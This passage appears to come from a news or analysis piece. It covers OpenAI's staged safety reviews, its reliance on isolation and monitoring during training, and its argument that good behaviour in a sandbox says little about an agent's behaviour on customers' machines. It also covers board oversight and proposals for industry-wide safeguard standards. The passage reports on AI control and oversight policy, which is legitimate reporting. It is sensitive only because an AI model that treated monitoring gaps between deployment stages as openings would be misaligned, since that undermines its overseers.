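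By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's good behaviour as it gains access to the outside world. Because the safeguards and the model's access change between stages, a clean record in a sandbox without internet access is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on a customer's computer. The record should therefore start again when internal use begins. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

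Competition makes it harder for a company to keep an exposure window closed. OpenAI complains that its pause was costly and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but says it decided this independently of any safety incidents. By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set level of ability. They did not say who would enforce them. They would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal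 code.
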